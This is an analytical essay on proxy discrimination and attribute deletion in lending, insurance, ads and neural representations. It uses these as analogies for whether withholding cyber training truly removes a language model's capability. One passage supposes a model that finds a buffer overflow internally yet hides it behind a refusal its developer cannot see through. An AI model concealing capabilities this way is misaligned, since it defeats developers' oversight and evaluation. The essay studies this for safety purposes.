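The intentional account comes from US constitutional law. Since *Feeney*, the case about hiring preferences for veterans, a neutral criterion has counted as a proxy only if someone chose it because of its effect on the protected group. Neither the insurer nor the bank did that, so on this account neither used a proxy. Intent may also not be enough. A university might favour applicants whose parents did not go to college because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students, and lawyers disagree about whether that makes the preference a proxy for race.

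### What the prohibition is for

Hellman thinks each account describes a way people use the word "proxy", and that nothing about proxies themselves could show which account is correct. Johnson thinks there is a correct account, and uses cases that feel morally dubious to help find it. Hellman objects that these feelings may instead reflect people's views about when a neutral trait *should* be treated like a protected one. This is a good objection, and Hellman accepts that her own examples affect readers in the same way.

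She therefore asks when the law should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on T. When it should, the decision-maker has to meet the heavier burden of justification that applies to decisions based on T, and may still succeed.

What makes one thing a proxy for another depends on the context. If a club member who can't attend a meeting appoints someone to vote for her, that person is her proxy because she chose him, whether or not their opinions correlate. If the club's president had chosen him, the rules might still call him her proxy, but he wouldn't be one in the sense that matters, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own will.

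For discrimination, the answer depends on two older disputes. The first is about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously sees a Black candidate as less qualified because of race. If discrimination depends on the reasons Jack would give himself, he has not discriminated by race, and only the intentional account of proxies makes sense. But if it depends on what caused his decision, he has, and all three accounts remain possible.

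The other dispute is about why the law protects some traits. Hellman believes that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by the first letter of their surname. On that view, having attended Wellesley, a women's college, is a proxy for sex. Zip code is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people associate lending by neighbourhood with its racist past. Being the first in the family to go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts the criterion to increase racial diversity. Hellman offers these verdicts as an illustration and doesn't defend the beliefs behind them in the draft. *Learning to Discriminate* makes the related point that software used in sentencing to predict reoffending might learn a perfect proxy for race, and that whether this is worse than an imperfect proxy depends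 on why discrimination is wrong.

The purpose of withholding a dangerous capability is less disputed. A developer withholds cyberattack training from a model so that people don't use it to attack anyone. An attack harms its victim just as much if nobody intended the model to have the skill, or if the skill has an innocent origin. The closest legal parallel is a ban on using genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz argue that such laws exist mainly to prevent particular outcomes, such as people with worrying test results struggling to find work, and that how those outcomes come about is secondary.

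For capabilities, the statistical account is therefore more useful than the other two when combined with evidence about what the model does. Intent still matters for judging the developer. If a company relabelled its hacking exercises as debugging practice and then announced that it had withheld cyber training, its removal claim would be dishonest.

### Seven elements of proxy discrimination

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Michael Carl Tschantz, 2022) breaks existing definitions down into seven relationships among the target T, the proxy P and the model's output Ŷ, such as a lender's credit score. Tschantz finds no set of these relationships that is clearly both necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The case for using the term gets stronger as more of the relationships hold and as they hold more strongly.

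To apply the elements to a capability, let T be specialised training in finding security flaws, P be ordinary programming skill, and Ŷ be the model's answer when someone shows it a program and asks where it is vulnerable. Suppose the program copies a user's name into a space with room for 20 characters without checking the name's length. A longer name will spill into the neighbouring memory. This flaw is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it to take control of the computer.

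*Capacity* is how accurately P can recreate T. A zip code has a lot of capacity to recreate race in a segregated city and less in a mixed one. For the model, capacity is how much of the missing security training a good programmer could work out unaided. Anyone who can follow the copying step by step can see that a long name will run past the end of the buffer, even if they have never heard of a buffer overflow.

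*Proxy use* means that P actually affects the output. A bank that has zip codes on file but ignores them is not using them. To test for use, one can change an applicant's zip code and see whether the score changes, either holding every other input fixed or letting the inputs that depend on zip code change too. These two tests can give different results. If the score is P + X, and X always equals −P among real applicants, changing P alone changes the score, but in practice the two inputs cancel out. The model with the buffer overflow uses its programming skill if it finds the flaw by following the code. It may not be using that skill if it recognises the program and repeats a published report of the flaw. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose capacity and use as legal tests for finding direct discrimination in algorithms under EU law.

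*Target unused* means that T itself plays no part in the output. A lender can show this by producing its list of inputs. Showing it is harder for a developer that withholds cyber tasks but trains on public web pages, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, because many of those pages discuss security flaws.

*Bottom-line impact* means that the outputs track T anyway. In lending, this means approval rates still differ by race. Tschantz cites a policy under which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, brings disparate-impact cases only when a firm's whole selection process, not just one step in it, disadvantaged a group. For a capability, bottom-line impact means that the model without security training finds roughly the same flaws as a model with it.

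The remaining three elements concern whether one of these relationships brings about another. Proxy use is *consequential* if it produces the bottom-line impact. If a bank uses zip codes but approves fewer Black applicants for an unrelated reason, its proxy use is not consequential. To test for this, Tschantz suggests running the model on many sets of applicants, blanking out the zip codes in a random half of the sets, and checking whether racial gaps are less common in that half. This tests the finished model, whereas testing the training method would mean retraining the model without zip codes.

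A developer could likewise try to suppress a finished model's programming skill, or train a second model on no code. If the first model had found the buffer overflow just by running an off-the-shelf scanner, losing much of its programming skill might make little difference.

*Substitution* occurs when the model uses P because it doesn't use T. An auditor can test for this by fitting a lending model with and without race and comparing the weight on zip code. If the weight is lower when race is included, zip code was substituting for race in the model without it. The comparison can mislead when two inputs predict the outcome equally well, because some methods split the weight between them regardless of which one is the proxy.

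The developer's version needs two models, one with security training and one without. If the trained model recognizes the overflow as a familiar pattern while the other has to trace the copying step by step, then programming skill has substituted for the training. If both models trace the copying, the security training made little difference.

*Capacity-induced use* occurs when the model uses P because P can recreate T. Tschantz interprets Prince and Schwarcz's definition this way. Capacity-induced use often accompanies substitution but doesn't have to, since some training methods give weight to every input that helps. Such a method might use zip code because it correlates with race, even when race is also available. In the programming case, training that rewards a model for repairing bugs will also reward it for noticing memory errors, some of which are security flaws. The model would then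 apply its programming skill to security flaws because that skill works on them.

To test for capacity-induced use, an auditor could train some models on data in which P can recreate T and others on data in which it can't. Tschantz admits there is no standard way to remove that capacity. For programming, the auditor would need a large body of realistic code whose bugs never had security consequences, and it is hard to see where they would get it.

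### Proxy use inside a program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine capacity and use into a definition that applies to the steps inside a program. They split the program into two parts, so that the first part computes an intermediate result and the second part takes it as an input. The program has proxy use of T if two things are true:

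1. The intermediate result is a proxy for T.
2. Changing that result, while holding the other inputs fixed, can change the final output.

In the strict version, P is a proxy for T only if each perfectly predicts the other, meaning there are functions f and g such that T = f(P) and P = g(T) with probability 1. A looser version sets thresholds for how strong the association and the influence must be.

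Requiring prediction in both directions makes the definition much narrower. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker's number reveals its user's sex, but a person's sex doesn't reveal which locker they use, so the number is not a proxy for sex. But if a program uses the number to work out which locker room the person is in, that intermediate result is a proxy.

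Datta and colleagues illustrate their definition with a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white zip codes, its program contains a step that in effect sorts applicants by race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, its program has no such step, although the bank could have inferred race from the zip codes. A bank trying to hide its discrimination might pick out white applicants by zip code but also make offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably turn it down. Offers and race no longer correlate, so an auditor who looked only at the bank's decisions would find nothing wrong, even though the program still contains the step that sorts people by race.

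This is why they inspect the program's text. They prove that no definition based only on the overall relation between inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable conditions:

- A model that is influenced by T directly has proxy use of T.
- Replacing an input with a formula that perfectly predicts it from the other inputs doesn't remove the proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
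- A model whose inputs are all independent of T can't have proxy use of T.

The conditions conflict because the effect of a proxy can cancel out once the steps are merged into a single function.

They also tried the method on a standard dataset of about 48,000 people, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions. The tree's first question was about relationship status, and the possible answers included "husband" and "wife". Their repair algorithm kept that question but simplified a later one about education, which brought the proxy's influence below the limit they had set.

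A language model that refuses to discuss security flaws could resemble the sneaky bank. It might work out where a buffer overflow is and then decline to say, and its developer could not tell this from the refusal. But Datta and colleagues designed their method for owners who are not trying to evade it and for programs with readable steps, such as decision trees. A language model's weights are not divided into such steps.

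### Why capacity alone makes almost everything a proxy

If capacity were enough to make something a proxy, almost everything would be one. Most variables correlate at least weakly with race, and Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which auditors search until they find a correlation. A correlation might be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. Some variables have capacity only in combination with others. For example, the language someone speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant if you also know which country they live in. Datta and colleagues point out that with enough inputs, any protected trait can be predicted from all of them together. A ban on inputs that can predict the trait would therefore rule out most machine-learned models.

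Capacity also depends on the learning method. Suppose T is the product of two harmless-looking numbers. A method that can only add up weighted inputs will struggle to recover T, while a method that can multiply will recover it exactly. More powerful methods are generally better at finding and using proxies, and something similar is probably true of language models. A weak model may have learned how a programming language copies text and how a computer lays out its memory without being able to combine the two, while a stronger model with the same knowledge may combine them and identify the overflow.

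Programming skill is only one of many proxies for security training. A model that reads English well can follow a security manual, and one that can do arithmetic can work out how far a long name will overflow its buffer. A developer who promised that no proxy with any capacity remained would therefore be wrong about every useful model. For the same reason, showing only that some capacity remains does not refute a more modest removal claim.

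Programming skill may not even be a proxy in the ordinary sense. Tschantz considers a doctor who uses a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The test result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because the allele is much more closely connected to the disease than race is. Similarly, understanding code is a large part of finding flaws in it, and security training may only improve an existing skill.

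Hellman discusses a similar puzzle about an employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users. Using a wheelchair could be a proxy for disability or an aspect of it, but she argues that the distinction makes no practical difference, because the law should treat the refusal as disability discrimination either way. The distinction also makes no difference to the victim of a cyberattack, but it matters to a developer deciding what to withhold. If most of the capability consists of understanding code, withholding security exercises removes only a small part of it.

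Unused capacity is also a more serious concern in AI than in lending, because people can often put it to use. A zip code that a bank's model ignores does no harm while the bank keeps that model. But a language model's users choose what to ask it, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. Anyone who claims to have removed a capability therefore has to state how closely the model's remaining skills can recreate what it lost, and how much time, expertise and outside help that would take. Bogen and colleagues' point that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules doesn't establish how hard the derivation is, since it could take a student an afternoon or a trained chemist several months.

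## Why does deleting the protected attribute leave much of its effect in place?

A lender that deletes race from its data still trains its model on past repayment records. If borrowers of one race repaid less often, the records show lower repayment wherever many of them lived, and the model learns to score applicants from those places lower. How much of the racial gap persists depends mainly on how well the other inputs predict race.

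### What a blind model predicts

Let Y be 1 if a borrower repays and 0 if not, let *a* be the protected attribute, and let *x* be everything else on the application. (P now means probability, not proxy.) A lender that knew the true repayment rates would score each applicant by E[Y | x, a], the rate among people with the same details and group. A *blind* model, which doesn't take *a* as an input, can at best learn E[Y | x], the rate among everyone with those details.

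Those people come from different groups. The chance that one of them repays is the sum, over the groups, of the chance of belonging to that group and repaying: P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1, a | x). Each term in that sum equals P(Y = 1 | x, a) · P(a | x), so

E[Y | x] = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] · P(a | x)

This holds for any data. The factor P(a | x) is the best possible estimate of a person's group from the other inputs, and it affects the blind model's score even if nobody calculates it.

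Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers. Members of group A repay 90 percent of the time and members of group B 70 percent, wherever they live. The customers live in two zip codes, one 90 percent A and the other 90 percent B. A model that predicts repayment from zip code alone gives everyone in the mostly-A zip code a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88, and everyone in the mostly-B one 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. Since nine-tenths of group A live in the mostly-A zip code, the group's average score is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.864. Group B's average is 0.736, which is 0.128 lower. A model that also used group membership would score the groups 0.20 apart, so the zip-code model keeps 64 percent of the gap.

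The zip code affects both the score the model gives each place and how many members of each group get that score. Each effect multiplies the gap by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 percent of the gap, remains. If the zip codes split 60/40 instead, each effect multiplies the gap by 0.2, and only 4 percent remains.

Banks usually turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, and a cut-off can bring back much of the gap that deletion removes in a mixed city. The last column of this table assumes that the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.80. With full information, it would lend to all of group A and none of group B.

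| Larger group's share of each zip code | Scores of the two zip codes | Average scores of the two groups | Share of the score gap that survives | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.900 and 0.700 | 100% | 100 points |
| 90% | 0.88 and 0.72 | 0.864 and 0.736 | 64% | 80 points |
| 70% | 0.84 and 0.76 | 0.816 and 0.784 | 16% | 40 points |
| 60% | 0.82 and 0.78 | 0.804 and 0.796 | 4% | 20 points |

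Deletion also changes who is harmed. A member of group A in the mostly-B zip code, who would have scored 0.90 under full information, now scores 0.72 and gets no loan.

The estimate of *a* does no harm if the group makes no difference once *x* is known, because the blind model is then averaging identical numbers. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives such an example, where the price is the same whether or not it uses the protected attribute. The groups may still pay different amounts on average, because their other characteristics differ.

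The identity also shows where the comparison with removed capabilities is weak. The lender deletes *a* but keeps Y, and the model learns from the repayment records which zip codes to score lower. A developer who withholds hacking exercises but still rewards a model for fixing bugs is in a similar position. But a developer who filters out papers on dangerous viruses removes both the knowledge and the examples of right answers, so much less of the remaining training rewards the model for working those answers out.

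### How weak proxies add up

Few single inputs sort people as well as the 90 percent zip codes do, but a model can combine many weak ones. Suppose a lender has five signals, each of which points to the right group 70 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent within each group. If the lender goes with the majority, it is right whenever at least three signals are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

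With eleven such signals, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. If the bank used the majority verdict in place of a zip code, 16 percent of the original score gap would remain with one signal, 45 percent with five and 71 percent with eleven.

Removing proxies one by one therefore achieves little at first. A lender that found and deleted two of the eleven signals would lower the accuracy of the majority vote only from 92 to 90 percent. The lender might also have trouble finding the signals, since none of the eleven looks like a strong proxy when tested alone.

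Real signals overlap, so they add up more slowly than this. A surname and the language someone speaks at home tend to be wrong about the same people, and five signals that always agreed would be no better than one. Instead of counting signals as votes, a trained model gives each input a weight that helps predict repayment. This can have much the same effect, and a neural network may also encode the attribute in its internal states. *Ignorance isn't bliss*, by Reid and O'Callaghan, lists some inputs that could together reveal a job applicant's gender, most of which a recruiter has good reasons to look at: choice of degree, past employers, part-time work and extracurricular activities.

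### A repair for the price

The lender can keep the zip code and still get rid of the estimate of *a*. It replaces P(a | x), the group's share among people with the same details, with P(a), the group's share of all customers:

Σₐ E[Y | x, a] · P(a)

The lender first trains a model with the protected attribute included. To score an applicant, it works out the score that person would get as a member of each group, then averages those scores with the same weights for everybody, so the calculation doesn't use the applicant's own group.

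The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method of this sort in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects and predict more accurately than a model that bans contentious inputs such as zip codes. The actuaries Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) worked out the mathematics for insurance, where EU law requires prices that don't depend on gender, in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. They describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as their own.

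In the bank example, the repair gives everyone a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, because the zip code helped predict repayment only as a clue to the group. If people in one zip code repaid less often regardless of their group, the repaired score would still reflect that.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health insurer whose female customers claim more often than its male customers and make up 85 percent of its smokers. An insurer that ignores gender will charge smokers about 30 percent more than non-smokers. After the repair the difference is about 9 percent, so most of the apparent cost of smoking arose because most smokers were women. Women cause 53.6 percent of the insurer's costs. They pay 47.8 percent of those costs if the insurer deletes gender and 45.7 percent after the repair. The repaired share is still slightly above women's 44.8 percent share of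 the portfolio because they smoke more than men.

The repaired prices bring in slightly too little money, enough to cover about 110.8 of the 112 claims. The insurer can fix this by raising the weight on women from 44.8 to 48.3 percent. A harder problem arises when a combination of characteristics never occurs. To price a policy for someone who went to a girls' college, the formula requires the claims of men who went there, and there aren't any. The insurer then has to drop the input or assume a figure for those claims.

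The main obstacle is that someone must collect the protected attribute to train the model. Lindholm and colleagues consider incomplete data, for example on ethnicity, one of the most critical problems in practice. American lenders would usually have to train on estimates of race. The repair also deliberately leaves some inequality in place. If one group has lower incomes, and income predicts repayment within every group, that group will still get fewer loans. The repair does not try to correct for past injustice, and it would work the same way if the invented insurer's men and women swapped places.

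### Making groups equal without looking at them

Some methods aim for equal outcomes by adjusting the model during training until it approves both groups at similar rates. They then leave the attribute out of the finished model's inputs. This appeals to a firm worried about both kinds of discrimination claim, because the groups do about equally well and the model doesn't use anyone's group as an input.

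Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that they combine the drawbacks of both approaches. A model without data on who belongs to the disadvantaged group can raise that group's approval rate only by favouring people who resemble its members. If the other inputs reveal the group completely, so that *a* = g(*x*) for some function g, the model can treat people exactly as it would if it had the attribute. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be as legally suspect as one that uses the attribute directly.

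When a model's inputs only partly reveal which group a person belongs to, equalising hiring rates between groups helps and harms the wrong people. In one simulation, an employer had always hired on work experience alone. The women had about 5 years of experience on average and the men about 11, and the women had longer hair. A model trained with a published method for equalising hiring rates brought the two rates close together by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule because their hair was short, while some long-haired men gained jobs.

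No employer would knowingly use hair length in a hiring model, so the researchers repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The correction turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those 43 applicants were women whose other details resembled the men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a correction favours applicants to subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning, so a woman who wants to study machine learning would be worse off.

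Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the attribute openly and give each group its own cut-off. They prove that this is the most accurate way to reach any chosen level of equality in approval rates. It also preserves the ranking within each group, so hair cannot move anyone ahead of a better-qualified member of the same group. On the admissions data, the women's predicted admission rate started at 71.4 percent of the men's. The published method raised it only to 77.6 percent. Separate cut-offs raised it to about 100 percent and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the published method did.

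The proof assumes that the lender or university knows the true probabilities, but in practice it has to estimate them. The law is a bigger difficulty, because separate cut-offs treat people differently by group, and an American lender may not use race as a variable at all. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of such treatment is debated.

The pricing repair also uses the attribute only in training, but this criticism mostly doesn't apply to it. The repair isn't meant to equalize the groups' results, so it doesn't need to favor people for resembling members of one group.

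### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook provided a rare chance to test deletion in a large commercial system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people and then found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement in March 2019, Facebook agreed to use a modified version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. The new version would drop some obvious proxies as well as protected attributes. It would not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, whom a user was "interested in", or zip code.

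Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference this made. They used public voter records from New York, which state each voter's gender, to make lists of 10,000 people with a known proportion of men. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience. They paid Facebook to show the same ad to both and compared who saw it.

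When the original list was all women, women made up 96.1 percent of the Lookalike ad's viewers and 91.2 percent of the Special Ad audience. When the list was all men, men made up more than 99 percent of the Lookalike audience and more than 95 percent of the Special Ad audience. The gap in the share of women between the two lists' audiences was still roughly nine-tenths as large after Facebook removed gender. The results for age were similar. A list of 18-to-24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with either tool.

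Race was harder to test because Facebook doesn't report it. Sapiezynski and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and estimated how many people from two large lists of voters, one Black and one white, fell into each audience. A Special Ad audience grown from 10,000 Black voters contained 62.3 percent of the large Black list and 12.3 percent of the white one. The Lookalike figures were 61.0 and 16.0 percent. The skew was therefore slightly wider after the removal in this comparison, but slightly smaller over 20 repetitions. Most people in these audiences were on neither list and their race is unknown, so the evidence on race is suggestive and weaker than the evidence on gender.

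They also posed as an employer seeking more people like its existing staff. They uploaded millions of made-up email addresses ending in "@fb.com", of which about 11,000 matched real accounts, and built a Special Ad audience from them. When they showed a job ad to this audience, 88 percent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. The difference presumably reflects the makeup of Facebook's own workforce.

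Part of the skew came from Facebook's delivery system, not its audience tool. The delivery system chooses which members of an audience see an ad, partly by predicting who will respond. When ads for supermarket jobs and AI jobs were aimed at the same audience, which was roughly balanced by gender, 72 percent of the people shown the supermarket ad were women and 66 percent of those shown the AI ad were men. Facebook could therefore have made its audiences perfectly neutral and still shown the ads to different groups of people.

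Sapiezynski and colleagues saw the result as a natural consequence of how such systems work, and did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. For that reason they criticised a rule HUD proposed in August 2019, which would have let a defendant answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that its model was predictive and did not rely on close proxies.

The government gave a different account. In June 2022 it sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta had let the tool's algorithm consider race, religion and sex. The complaint treats Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences as one tool, so it is unclear whether the allegation covers Special Ad Audiences, which was supposed to ignore some of these traits. No court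 tested the allegation, and the outside audit could not settle the matter because it measured only what the system did.

Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with those who did, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts the ad's bids to narrow the difference. If men should get half of an ad's views but get only 40 percent, the variance is 10 percent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, from January 2023, required Meta to keep variance within 10 percent for 91.7 percent of ads by sex and 81.0 percent by estimated race, under court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta had promised in 2019 not to use zip codes to choose audiences, but it now needed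 them to estimate users' race and check whether its ads were reaching different groups.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of identical ads, one run with the new system and one without. The system reduced variance, but its ads reached fewer people and cost the advertiser more for each person reached. The settlement counts how many times users see an ad, so Meta could also meet its targets by showing the ad repeatedly to the same few people, or by showing it less to the group that had been seeing it most. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design, and measuring outcomes does not require it.

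### The case for deleting it anyway

Höltgen and Oliver, who defended fairness through unawareness in 2025, accept that deleting the protected attribute doesn't guarantee fairness. They argue that including it can make the gap between groups larger than necessary, with almost no gain in accuracy.

The argument depends on applicants near the cut-off. Suppose a model approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and a hundred applicants each have a 52 percent chance of repaying. Approving them all would be right about 52 times and refusing them all about 48 times, so a model that refuses them all makes only about four more mistakes. When many applicants are close to the cut-off, many models are almost equally accurate, but some treat the groups much more equally than others. Deleting the attribute is an easy way to get one of these more equal models.

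Logistic regression, a very common method for this kind of prediction, is especially likely to widen the gap if it is given the attribute. It adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, so it subtracts the same penalty from the total of everyone in the disadvantaged group. A penalty that lowers a 95 percent chance to 90 percent will lower a 68 percent chance to 50 percent. The penalty therefore lowers the probability most around the cut-off, where it changes decisions.

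One demonstration used New York census data and two small models that predicted whether someone earned at least $50,000. The first model used education and sex, and the second used only education. The first predicted a high income for men with a two-year college degree, but for women only if they had a master's degree. It predicted a high income for 47.7 percent of men and 21.2 percent of women. In the second model, the figures were 38.9 percent for men and 44.9 percent for women, with women higher because more of them had advanced degrees. Removing sex lowered accuracy only from 70.0 to 69.9 percent.

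In larger tests on American census data and Swiss unemployment records, removing the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1 percent, and it narrowed the gap in positive predictions by roughly 15 to 80 percent. The gap narrowed most for sex. For race in the census data, it narrowed by only about 20 percent.

Höltgen and Oliver also looked at a model Austria's employment service designed to decide which job seekers should get expensive training. It lowered women's scores because of their gender, and lowered them further if they had to care for someone, but it did not lower men's scores for caring. As a result, it put 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men in the group whose prospects were too poor to qualify. Its defenders said it reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they built a similar model from the Swiss records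 by combining many decision trees. With gender included, the model excluded 8.3 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men. Without it, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 percent, and the model ranked people almost exactly as well. The defenders' argument is weak if a model can exclude fewer women and still rank people about as well.

Deletion worked well in these results, but the tables had only between 9 and 28 columns besides the protected attribute. Deletion achieved much less at Facebook, which could draw on far more information about each user, as we would expect from the sums on weak proxies. Höltgen and Oliver also did not compare deletion with stronger measures such as separate cut-offs.

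Deleting the protected attribute can even widen the gap between groups. Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a firm whose female applicants tended to have less experience than equally suitable men. Women were about 34 percent of the applicants and 27 percent of those selected by a model that used gender. When gender was deleted, women's share of those selected fell to 17 percent, and accuracy fell from 77 to 74 percent. The original model had adjusted for women's shorter careers, but the model without gender applied the same average relationship between experience and suitability to everyone. To find out in advance whether deletion will widen or narrow the gap, a firm has to train both models and compare their results by gender, which it can't do if it never recorded anyone's gender.

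## Can an attribute be erased from a model's internals instead?

A lender that can't find every proxy among its inputs can look for the protected attribute inside the model instead. A neural network turns each application into long lists of numbers before it gives an answer, and those lists combine clues about race from the applicant's surname, zip code and job title. If the lender could erase race there, it would not need to find each proxy. Erasure methods have improved a great deal, but each works only against certain ways of detecting the attribute. Erasure also reduces accuracy when the attribute is related to what the lender wants to predict.

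### Probes

An *internal representation* is the list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for an input. BERT, an early language model, represents a short biography as 768 numbers. No single number has to stand for "woman" or "nurse", but it may be possible to infer both from all 768 together.

To check for gender, a researcher runs thousands of biographies through the network, saves the numbers it computes internally, and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict gender from them. The researcher then tests the probe on other biographies. If half of those describe women, a probe that is right half the time does no better than guessing. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts gender from the total. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of numbers.

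A successful probe shows that the representation has what Tschantz calls the capacity to recreate gender, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers erase gender from the representation and see whether the network's output changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this test depends on an eraser that removes gender and leaves the rest of the representation alone.

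### Early attempts

One way to remove an attribute is to train the network against a probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained one network to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict from the first one's representation whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, a stand-in for the author's race. They also trained the first network to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50 percent, which is chance level because the two groups were the same size.

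Elazar and Goldberg then gave the finished representations to a fresh classifier with the same design as the adversary. It identified the group 56 percent of the time on the same tweets and 59.7 percent on new ones, compared with 64.5 percent without an adversary, so the method had removed some of the information. On the task of detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user, fresh classifiers recovered race 63.1 percent of the time, gender 58.5 percent and age group 57.3 percent.

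Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some cases. Five adversaries lowered the figure for race to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. The cause of the remaining leakage is only partly clear. Fresh classifiers could also recover race from the training tweets, so the network had not just memorised how to hide it there. Tweets from which classifiers repeatedly recovered the author's race tended to contain rarer words, which the network probably had little practice disguising.

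Even an accuracy of 56 percent can matter, because weak signals add up here as they do in lending. At that accuracy, a majority vote over 101 tweets by one author would be right about 89 percent of the time if the errors were independent.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he". One method for removing this bias moved every gender-neutral word to the middle of that line. Another trained new vectors that put gender into a single number, which users could drop.

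Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted their repaired vectors into two clusters without using any gender information. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words under the first method and 85.6 percent under the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words correctly classified 88.9 percent of 4,000 others under the first method and 96.5 percent under the second. The repair had moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which could still act as proxies for gender. These words were among the most biased in the vocabulary, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary words.

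Training a network to treat groups equally can make the attribute easier to read from its internals. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022) trained networks to label photographs of celebrities, for example as smiling or attractive, with a penalty for giving a label to two groups at different rates. They tried 72 combinations of label and group, each with twelve penalty strengths, and then trained a linear probe to predict the group from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty was associated with a more accurate probe. For the label "attractive", the probe's accuracy on gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98 percent.

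A network has to identify a group's members to favour them, as the hiring model did when it favoured long hair. Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that explicitly estimated gender and shifted its scores to match. It reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy would. When they swapped the gender estimate, up to 30 percent of people got a different label, whereas retraining changes only about 7 percent of labels. They argue that such networks probably commit disparate treatment under US law in areas such as hiring. Equal outputs are therefore no evidence that a network has lost the attribute, although gender is unusually easy to see in a photograph and the result doesn't cover methods that try to erase the attribute from the last layer.

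### Linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the contest between networks with a formula. They proved that a representation hides group membership from linear classifiers if and only if every group has the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. So if the averages for men and women coincide, every linear classifier gives both the same average score, and none can beat a constant guess on the standard (convex) measures of error that training minimises.

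Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages coincide in three steps:

1. Rescale the representations so that they vary equally in every direction and no direction correlates with another.
2. Find the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and remove all variation along it.
3. Undo the rescaling.

The rescaling keeps the overall change as small as possible. On BERT's representations of biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

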